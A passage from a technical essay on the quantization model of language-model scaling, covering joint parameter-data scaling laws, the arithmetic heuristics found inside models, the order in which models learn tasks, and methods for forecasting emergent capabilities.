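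Another test would be to compare the same architecture trained on limited text repeated many times and on new text throughout. If every quantum requires a minimum number of different examples, faster learning can't make up for missing ones, so the data exponent should return to about 0.26 with repeated text and be higher with new text.

### When parameters and data both run short

The original model has a more basic problem when both resources are limited. Let $n_N$ be the number of quanta for which a network has enough parameters, and $n_D$ the number for which it has enough data. The network learns the smaller of the two:

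$$n=\min(n_N,\,n_D)$$

More text doesn't help a network that has room for 1,000 quanta and enough data to learn 10,000, and more parameters don't help one that has room for 10,000 but data for only 1,000. Real networks, however, usually benefit from both.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of web text. They repeated the text up to 64 times and tuned the training settings for every combination of network size and amount of text. For the smallest network trained on the least text, increasing the number of parameters 20-fold lowered the loss by 0.28 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), while using four times as much text lowered it by about 0.27 nats. Under the minimum rule, at most one of these changes could have lowered the loss.

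The Chinchilla law lets both resources help, but it adds their effects separately. The benefit of going from $D_1$ to $D_2$ tokens is

$$\frac{B}{D_1^{\alpha_D}}-\frac{B}{D_2^{\alpha_D}}$$

and *N* does not appear in it. A tiny network should therefore gain exactly as much from extra text as a huge one. Fitted to the results of Xu and colleagues, the law puts the gain from four times as much text at 0.35 nats for every size. Reconstructed from their fits and prediction errors, the actual gain was about 0.27 nats for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest. Larger networks learned more from the same additional text.

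To allow for this, one can add the reciprocals of $n_N$ and $n_D$:

$$\frac{1}{n}=\frac{1}{n_N}+\frac{1}{n_D}$$

A network with enough parameters for 1,000 quanta and enough data for 1,000 now learns 500. Doubling its parameters raises this to 667, whereas under the minimum rule it would have no effect. Since the reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the resulting law for *N* parameters and *U* tokens of distinct text is

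$$L(N,U)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N}+\frac{B}{U^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With unlimited data, the loss falls with exponent α, and with unlimited parameters it falls with exponent α/(1+α), as in the original theory. Xu and colleagues also tested a more flexible version, SoftQ, which raises the numbers of quanta to a power ρ before adding their reciprocals:

$$\frac{1}{n^{\rho}}=\frac{1}{n_N^{\rho}}+\frac{1}{n_D^{\rho}}$$

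SoftQ's additional parameter ρ sets how sharply the scarcer resource limits learning. SoftQ matches the law above when ρ = 1 and approaches the minimum rule as ρ grows. The table gives each law's typical error in nats on all 20 combinations, on the five with 400 million tokens when the law is fitted only to the other 15, and on separate experiments by Kim and colleagues. Muennighoff and colleagues designed their law for repeated text.

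| Law | Fitted numbers | All 20 results | 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Joint law based on quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The scaling law based on quanta has about half the error of the Chinchilla law with one fewer constant to fit, and it also does better on results not used in the fitting. This supports the idea that parameters and data limit the same underlying quantity.

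It is much weaker evidence that this quantity counts discrete skills. Xu and colleagues note that the quantization model does not determine how the two limits should combine, so the sum of reciprocals is just a convenient choice. The best value of ρ was 0.80 on their own results and 1.45 on those of Kim and colleagues. The theory does not explain why the limit was softer than the sum of reciprocals in the first case and sharper in the second.

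A law of this type doesn't require quanta either. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in 2020 that combined the two resources inside a single power. SoftQ turns into Kaplan's law, apart from the irreducible loss, when ρ equals 1 + α. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's coupling with the Chinchilla exponents and tests the result on Farseer, a different set of training runs. The combined law had about half the error of the Chinchilla law within the range of the data and about a third of its error when predicting larger models, though the two did almost equally well on the most distant predictions.

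The fitted value of α is also hard to reconcile with the theory, in which α describes how quickly frequency of use in the text falls from the most common quanta to the rarest. The joint law gave an α of 0.14 for the results of Xu and colleagues and 0.50 for those of Kim and colleagues, although both groups took their text from the same web collection. Halving the reducible loss takes about 170 times as many quanta with the first value and 4 times as many with the second. The estimated irreducible loss also differs, at 0.23 nats in the first fit and 2.32 in the second. Small experiments can't determine the irreducible loss well, and a lower estimate of it generally goes with a smaller α. A law can thus predict losses accurately within a limited range without giving a reliable estimate of the frequencies that supposedly produce them.

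### Skills missing from a smooth curve

Even a perfect power law would not show that a network has learned every common skill. In his January 2026 essay, Michaud considers a network that misses one quantum in every *M*. Suppose these are the ones at ranks *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on. Their combined use frequency is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}p_{jM}=\frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(jM)^{-(\alpha+1)}=M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

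With the same gain *b* − *a* from every quantum, a network of unlimited size would still have a loss of

$$a+(b-a)\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The quanta the network can learn have the same distribution as before, but there are fewer of them by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. Their contribution to the loss still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. The network therefore has the same exponent as one without gaps but levels off at a higher loss.

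If each quantum saves 5 bits and the exponent is 0.083, as Michaud and colleagues measured on the Pythia models, then missing every tenth quantum raises the floor by 0.41 bits, and missing every hundredth raises it by 0.03 bits. Researchers would have trouble noticing either, because they don't know where the floor should be. The original Chinchilla fit put the irreducible loss at 1.69 nats, while *Chinchilla Scaling* analyzed the same experiments and put it at 1.82 nats, a difference of 0.18 bits. Under the same assumptions, missing one quantum in 22 would raise the floor by that much.

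The curve alone also doesn't show which skills are missing. A network might lack the tenth most useful quantum, which would matter on many examples, but still acquire quanta a million times rarer.

The exponent stays the same only because the gaps are spread evenly along the Q Sequence. If a network could learn 71 per cent of the quanta around rank 1,000 but only half of those around rank one million, the exponent would rise from 0.083 to about 0.14. The curve would look steeper because the loss from the unlearnable quanta would become part of the floor, leaving less for the network to learn. So a steeper scaling law doesn't necessarily mean that a network can learn more.

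Merrill and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why their hybrid learns more efficiently than a transformer. They assume that an architecture can fully express only a random subset of tasks (their word for quanta), independent of frequency. A network might learn the other tasks only partly, or need more parameters and examples to learn them. Let ε be the share of tasks that the architecture can't fully express, Δ the gain from a task it can fully express, and Δ′ the gain from one it can't. The floor is then ε(Δ − Δ′) higher than if the architecture could fully express every task, and the exponents do not change.

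In their experiments, the hybrid's coefficient *B* was 12 per cent lower than the transformer's when both had the same exponents. Because the exponent is so small, the transformer needed about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to reduce the data term to the same level. They found no clear difference in the floor or in the coefficient for parameters. They conclude that, of the versions they considered, the one in which inexpressible tasks merely require more examples fits best.

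Merrill and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation. A variant of the recurrent layers that researchers believe is less expressive scaled almost as well, so something else may explain the hybrid's advantage. The team also warns against relying on the quantization model's precise numerical predictions.

### What larger networks keep and add

If a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, researchers should find the same mechanisms in both. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked the circuits for a few simple language tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The models acquired these abilities, and the types of attention heads behind them, after about the same amount of text regardless of size. The specific heads involved sometimes changed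 during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and it could also appear in models of different sizes. Gould and colleagues similarly found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

These findings fit the claim that networks keep their common mechanisms as they grow. But circuits tended to be larger in larger models, and the quantization model assumes that a quantum takes up the same number of parameters in every network. If the number of parameters per quantum grew as $N^{0.2}$, for example, the number of quanta would grow only as $N^{0.8}$, and a measured parameter exponent of 0.083 would correspond to an α of 0.10. A larger circuit doesn't prove that the skill needs more parameters, though, because a network with spare capacity may spread the same computation over more heads.

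It is much harder to show that the mechanisms larger models add are rarer. Tigges and colleagues chose abilities that small models can acquire, so we can learn from their results which mechanisms persist, but little about which ones larger models add.

Two networks with similar average losses may also have learned different things. Xu and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter networks in two ways, one of which included extra training on texts with some tokens hidden. The extra training lowered the average loss by only 0.03 nats, but the loss fell by at least 1 nat on 6.6 per cent of the tokens and rose by at least 1 nat on 5.4 per cent. If both networks had learned quanta in strictly the same order, the one with the lower average loss should hardly ever have done worse on a token. The differences could be due partly to chance, so establishing how much the method mattered would require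 comparing two networks trained in the same way.

Most of the largest improvements did not involve rare words. On the 0.1 per cent of tokens where the extra training helped most, the correct token was often a common one, such as "and" or a comma, that followed an unusual name, a mixture of scripts or garbled web text. A network might do better there because it has learned many rare patterns, or because it has become less affected by irrelevant details in any text. The second ability would be a common skill that the other network had learned less well.

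### Rare skills and hard skills

A small network may lack a skill because the skill is rarely useful or because it is hard to learn. Keeping track of changes may be a skill that is often useful but hard to learn. Readers need it to remember who has the key in a story after several people have passed it on, or to know a variable's value in a program after a series of updates. Merrill and colleagues tested this skill with short programs. As the number of updates grew, the transformer's accuracy fell rapidly, while the recurrent network and the hybrid remained almost perfect. Theory suggests that this happens because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it predicts the next token.

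According to Merrill and colleagues, a network that can't express such a task may still approximate it with a large table of common cases. As a transformer grows, it could then add cases to the table, most frequent first. Its loss curve would look as if it were learning rarer and rarer skills, although each new case would be a partial substitute for the same common skill. Counting these cases as quanta would describe how the network improves, but a different architecture might replace the table with one mechanism.

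Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the training text. They would choose a skill that a large network has and a small one lacks, then give the small network many more examples of it. If the small network learns the skill, perhaps while losing a rarer one, the skill had probably been too rare in the original text. If it still fails, the skill is too hard for a network of that size. This happened in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where the smallest transformers all failed on the longer sums even though they had trained only on addition.

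## Do skills found inside a model predict which tasks it can do?

If the skills that researchers find inside a network are real units, knowing them should help predict its behaviour. Someone who relies on a finished model may want to know whether it will get a particular example right, such as 226 − 68. Someone adapting a model to a new task may want to know which earlier training will transfer. Developers and regulators may want to know when a model still in training, or a larger one, will learn a task. A method that works for one of these purposes may be useless for another. Predicting single answers, for instance, requires a detailed account of one model, while forecasts often concern a model that doesn't exist yet.

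### Which sums a model gets right

Arithmetic suits the first kind of prediction because researchers can list every example and its answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a bare calculation such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and an answer that fits into one token.

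They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on another calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Only a few attention heads mattered. The most general ones copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the upper half of the model produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these layers were enough for each operation.

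Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded to remainders or to patterns of digits. Together, several such rules can determine an answer that no single one does. Suppose three neurons respond to 226 − 68. One promotes results from 150 to 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning an unordered collection of rules of thumb.

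An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the selected neurons to at least one rule. For a match, the calculations that a neuron responded to most strongly had to overlap by at least 60 per cent with those the rule covers. This threshold is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. For example, half of all calculations start with an even number, so a random half of the calculations would overlap with a rule covering even first numbers by about 50 per cent.

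The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the calculations it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other calculations less. The model failed a calculation far more often when the researchers switched off neurons for several rules that apply to it than when they switched off the same number of neurons for other rules. The rules therefore help predict which calculations the model will get wrong after an ablation.

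They are much worse at predicting which answers the intact model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong answers had more associated neurons on average, whereas they should have had fewer if the model fails because too few rules apply. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly stronger for the calculations the model got right.

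One reason may be that the correct answer has to score higher than every wrong answer. Suppose the rules add 6 points to the correct answer's score in one calculation and 5 in another. If they also add 7 points to a wrong answer in the first and 3 in the second, the model gets only the second right, although its rules supported the correct answer less there. Moreover, measuring that support requires running the model on the problem, which already shows whether it succeeds. To predict success in advance, researchers would have to derive the rules from some calculations and use them to score every possible answer to others. Their predictions would also have to be more accurate than always predicting success, which would be right 97 per cent of the time for Llama3-8B on addition. Multiplication, which the model got right 84 per cent of the time, would be a more informative test.

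Predicting whether a model will succeed doesn't necessarily require knowing the mechanism. The nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't fairly well, although switching them off hardly changed its accuracy. Such neurons could be used to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. But the probability that a model assigns to its own answer is available without extra computation, so a predictor based on neurons should have to be more accurate than one based on that probability.

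If the bag of heuristics is the right description, arithmetic is also unlikely to be a single quantum. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons that followed rules at the end of training had taken on those roles gradually, over many checkpoints. Each rule could still have appeared suddenly, but no single addition module switched on. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the result may not extend to models that read numbers one digit at a time, because those models could more easily use the method children learn at school.

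### Which tasks transfer to one another

If two tasks use the same units, training on one should help with the other. Wang and colleagues tested this with skill neurons, whose activations predict a task's correct label. They took artificial tokens tuned for one task, used them unchanged on another, and checked whether the overlap between the two tasks' skill neurons predicted how well the tokens worked on the second task.

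Su and colleagues had already proposed an indicator of how much two tuned prompts activate the same neurons. Its rank correlation with actual transfer averaged 0.53 over seven tasks. When Wang and colleagues counted only the 20 per cent of neurons most predictive for the target task, the correlation rose to 0.71. The ranking of these neurons didn't depend much on the words the model had to fill in as labels. With random words, the rankings still had an average correlation of 0.87 with one another.

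For example, suppose that six tasks could transfer to a seventh and that their true order, from best to worst, is ABCDEF. An indicator that ranks them CBADFE has a correlation of 0.71 with the true order, and one that ranks them CBAFED has a correlation of 0.54. Either indicator would lead someone to start from C, which is only the third best.

The improvement suggests that skill neurons carry information about transfer that other neurons obscure, but it doesn't show that they predict transfer better than task type does. Three of the seven tasks were on sentiment, two on the relation between sentences and two on topics. If tasks of the same type always transferred best, ranking those tasks first and treating all the others as equal would give an average correlation of about 0.73, without looking inside the model. A harder test would include tasks whose apparent similarity doesn't predict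 how well they transfer.

The indicator also saves little work. To find a target task's skill neurons, researchers need labelled examples and must tune a prompt for that task, and once they have that prompt they hardly need one from another task. They could measure transfer directly by trying each existing prompt on the labelled examples. Transfer can also work in only one direction, as Panigrahi and colleagues found with their grafts for recognising paraphrases, but the plain overlap between two sets of neurons is the same in both directions. Wang and colleagues tested only English classification tasks on RoBERTa, so the method's value for current models that write text is unknown.

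### Forecasting a skill from its use frequency

If the quantization model is right, researchers could forecast when a network will learn a skill by measuring how often that skill is useful. Suppose a known skill that helps on one example in 10,000 appears after a billion tokens of training. A skill that helps on one example in a million is 100 times rarer, so it should appear after 100 billion tokens if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. In multitask sparse parity, Michaud and colleagues measured learning time proportional to $p^{-0.81}$, where $p$ is the skill's frequency. Under that relation, the rarer skill should appear after about 42 billion tokens.

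The model's assumption of equal capacity per quantum gives a similar forecast for the number of parameters *N* that a network needs to reach a skill with use frequency *p*:

$$N\propto p^{-1/(\alpha+1)}$$

A skill 100 times rarer requires about 70 times as many parameters if α is 0.083, and about 22 times as many if α is 0.50. Both values come from published fits, so the choice of α changes the forecast by a factor of about three.

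Estimating *p* is even harder. Counting the sums in a text collection would not give the use frequency of addition, because a model can copy or memorise some of them, and addition also helps where no plus sign appears, such as in the total on an invoice. QDG, which groups tokens by their gradients, can't help either, because it uses only tokens that the model already predicts well. People or another model could label a sample of text, but the labels for rare skills would have to be extremely accurate. In 10 million tokens, a skill with a frequency of one in a million would help on about 10, while a labeller that wrongly marks one token in 10,000 would add about 1,000 false cases.

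If a larger model already has the skill, researchers could disable it there and count the tokens on which the loss rises. If the ablation harmed nothing else, this count would give the skill's frequency, which they could use in forecasts for other models. This method wouldn't work for a skill that no model has. Researchers could also train a small model on examples of the skill and check which tokens of ordinary text it predicts better afterward. Part of the improvement might come from the format of the examples, so they would need to compare it with a second model trained on a different skill in the same format. Even a perfect estimate of frequency would ignore the skill's difficulty and prerequisites, so researchers need a measure of learning order that they can check on real models.

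### The order in which models learn tasks

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured this order directly. They propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, according to which different models acquire skills in a similar order and learn composite tasks after their parts. To test it, they wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. Most of the composite tasks chain simple operations:

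| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form the "-ing" form | run | running |
| Form the "-ing" form in capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Translate from Spanish | hola | hello |
| Translate from Spanish and reverse | hola | olleh |

They compared ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. For each model they used about 20 checkpoints, none saved after the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80 per cent of the task's examples exactly right. Tasks that a model never acquired tied for last in its order of acquisition.

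The order was similar across models. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form, and then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Rank correlations for the 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Amber and Crystal, the two LLM360 models, had a correlation of 0.87, although Crystal's training data contained much more code. This may be slight evidence against frequency as the main cause, since different training texts should change the order if frequency set it. But none of the tasks involved programming, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each task came up in the training texts.

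The agreement depends heavily on how one decides when a model has learned a task. In a further comparison of nine models, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at either a fixed level of accuracy or a share of the model's own best result on the task.

| A task counts as acquired when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
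| half of the model's best result | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best result | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer a fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of its poor final accuracy early without being able to do the task. This objection is sensible, but a fixed threshold is also biased. It gives late dates to tasks whose accuracy rises slowly or levels off just below the threshold, so part of the agreement may reflect which tasks are hard rather than when learning starts. All four definitions would give almost the same order if every task jumped from zero to nearly perfect accuracy in one step. Their disagreement shows that many of these tasks improved in some other way.

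In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the order were random, the composite would come last in only about 25 cases and first in another 25. However, Liu and colleagues included ties in the 54 cases, and ties must have been common with so many tasks and so few checkpoints.

The result is also weaker evidence of dependence than it seems. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85 per cent of the time, it will get both right only about 72 per cent of the time. The parts would then pass the 80 per cent threshold before the composite, even if learning them did nothing to make the composite easier to learn. The three cases in which the composite came before both parts all involved giving the first letter. The separate test of this skill used whole sentences, while the composites used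 single words, so the test may have been harder than the step the composite required.

### Predicting learning curves from internal states

A stable order already permits a rough forecast without any knowledge of a model's internals: the next tasks it acquires will probably be those that other models acquired next. Liu and colleagues also tested whether internal states contain information about learning. For each task *i*, they averaged a model's activations at the last position of prompts that it answered correctly, which gave one list of numbers, $v_i$. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of tasks:

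$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. To predict the learning curve of a composite task, they left it out and combined the curves of the other tasks:

$$\hat a(t)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(t)$$

The accuracy of task *j* at time *t* is $a_j(t)$. The weights $w_j$ depend only on the similarities, so they stay the same throughout training. If "translate from French, in capitals" resembles "translate from French, in lower case", the second task's accuracy curve will have a large weight in the prediction for the first.

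Liu and colleagues made predictions for 26 composite tasks in each of nine models. The table shows their results averaged over the models. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, and the error is the average distance between them.

| Curves used for the prediction | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and composite tasks | 0.75 | 11 percentage points |
| Simple tasks only | 0.69 | 24 percentage points |

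The error more than doubled without the other composite tasks, so much of the success came from composite tasks similar to the missing one rather than from knowledge of its parts. This makes it harder to predict new abilities by combining elementary skills.

R² does not show this because it ignores the height of a curve. If accuracy rises from 0 to 20, 60 and 80 per cent and the predictions are 0, 10, 30 and 40, R² is a perfect 1, but the average error is 20 points. In the largest model, OLMo-2 with 13 billion parameters, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86 when only simple tasks were available, while the error rose from 10 to 24 points. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so nearly any of them will correlate with the others. The fair baseline is the average curve of all the other tasks, which requires no internal measurements.

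To predict a task's accuracy after 500 billion tokens, the method needs the other tasks' accuracy at that same point, so its predictions are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The researchers could also describe a task in terms of the model's internals only after the model had answered some of its prompts correctly, so the method can't be used on a task the model always fails. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks whose accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that required reversing a word, so they didn't test whether the method can predict that a model will fail to learn a task.

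### Forecasts that use no internal units

Researchers can also predict performance on a task from scores alone, by extrapolating them once a model does better than chance. OpenAI did this successfully over a 1,000-fold increase in computing power, though Lourie and colleagues later found that simple trends fit only a minority of tasks. The method doesn't work while all available models score at chance, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

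Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way around this. A model that fails a task when it sees only a few examples in the prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on many. The more examples it trains on, the weaker a model can be and still learn the task. The researchers described each score by a flat line followed by a rising one:

$$\text{score}=A\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

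*L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is the rate of improvement after the loss falls below the turning point *E*. They then fitted a curve to show how *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{a}+C$$

Suppose models start to improve at a loss of 2.1 nats when fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and at 2.0 nats when fine-tuned on 500. If each further tenfold reduction in examples lowers that loss by another 0.1 nats, a model that sees only 5 examples in its prompt should start to improve at about 1.8 nats.

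Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model from 2023, and checked its predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They predicted the turning point to within 0.1 nats on all four tests. They also measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the later checkpoints.

| Test | Increase in computing power over which the forecast succeeded |
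|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9-fold |

These are the earliest forecasts that succeeded. On GSM8K, a forecast based on later checkpoints narrowly failed, so it is uncertain how far ahead the method can predict. It also can't predict as far ahead as extrapolation from scores that are already above chance.

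Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check, because it concerned a LLaMA 2 model larger than any that existed. The three LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a test called APPS. They predicted that progress would begin once the loss fell 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Such forecasts are demanding because a small error in loss means a large error in model size. If 0.15 nats corresponds to 4.6 times as many parameters, an error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success on the other tests, corresponds to a factor of between two and three.

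Despite these limits, this method makes a forecast in a way that predicting learning curves does not, because it uses models that fail a task to predict when stronger models will begin to succeed. It does this without locating a neuron or defining a quantum. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning creates a skill or brings out one the model already had, and probably only internal evidence can settle that. For forecasting, though, an internal method is worth the extra effort only if it predicts better.

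### A forecast fixed in advance

A fair test of whether internal measurements help predict which tasks a model can do would start before the model is trained. Suppose a planned model will use ten times as much computing power as the largest existing model in its family. An independent group chooses 60 tasks that the existing models fail, including some that the new model will probably fail too. Two teams predict which tasks the new model will be able to do, using the same checkpoints, training text and computing budget. One team may use only behavioural evidence, including fine-tuning results and the order in which other models learned similar tasks. The other may also use internal measurements.

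For every task, each team publishes a probability that the new model will learn it and an estimate of when. The organisers should define in advance what counts as learning a task, for example 80 per cent accuracy at three checkpoints in a row, and repeat the scoring with a lower threshold. They should also record two simple forecasts for comparison, one that gives every task the same date and one that assumes the new model will learn the tasks in the same order as earlier models.

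The internal team would have to commit to both a procedure and its results. It might estimate how often each skill is used by briefly training a small model on it, as described above, and set the time scale using tasks that existing models have already learned. If a skill that helps on one example in 10,000 appeared after 5 billion tokens, a skill 40 times rarer should appear after about 200 billion. If the team expects a prerequisite to delay a skill, it has to name the prerequisite before training starts, because otherwise it could use one to explain any skill that appeared later than predicted.

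A second training run should change the text, for example by doubling the number of passages that call for ten of the skills. With a theory of use frequency, the internal team might be able to predict the effect with less computation than the behavioural method needs. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which had different training data, would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, but they needed checkpoints already trained on the new data. The internal team would have to make its forecast from the text alone. For the skill expected after 200 billion tokens, it should now predict about 100 billion, because the passages that call for that skill are twice as common.

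The main result would be how much the error of the behavioural forecast falls when the organisers combine it with the internal measurements, using a rule set beforehand. Suppose the behavioural forecasts are typically off by a factor of two in computing power. If adding the internal estimates reduces this to 1.4 on the new tasks, and does so again in a second family of models, the estimates contain information that performance alone doesn't reveal. If the error stays at two, developers who want forecasts would do better to spend the money on fine-tuning.
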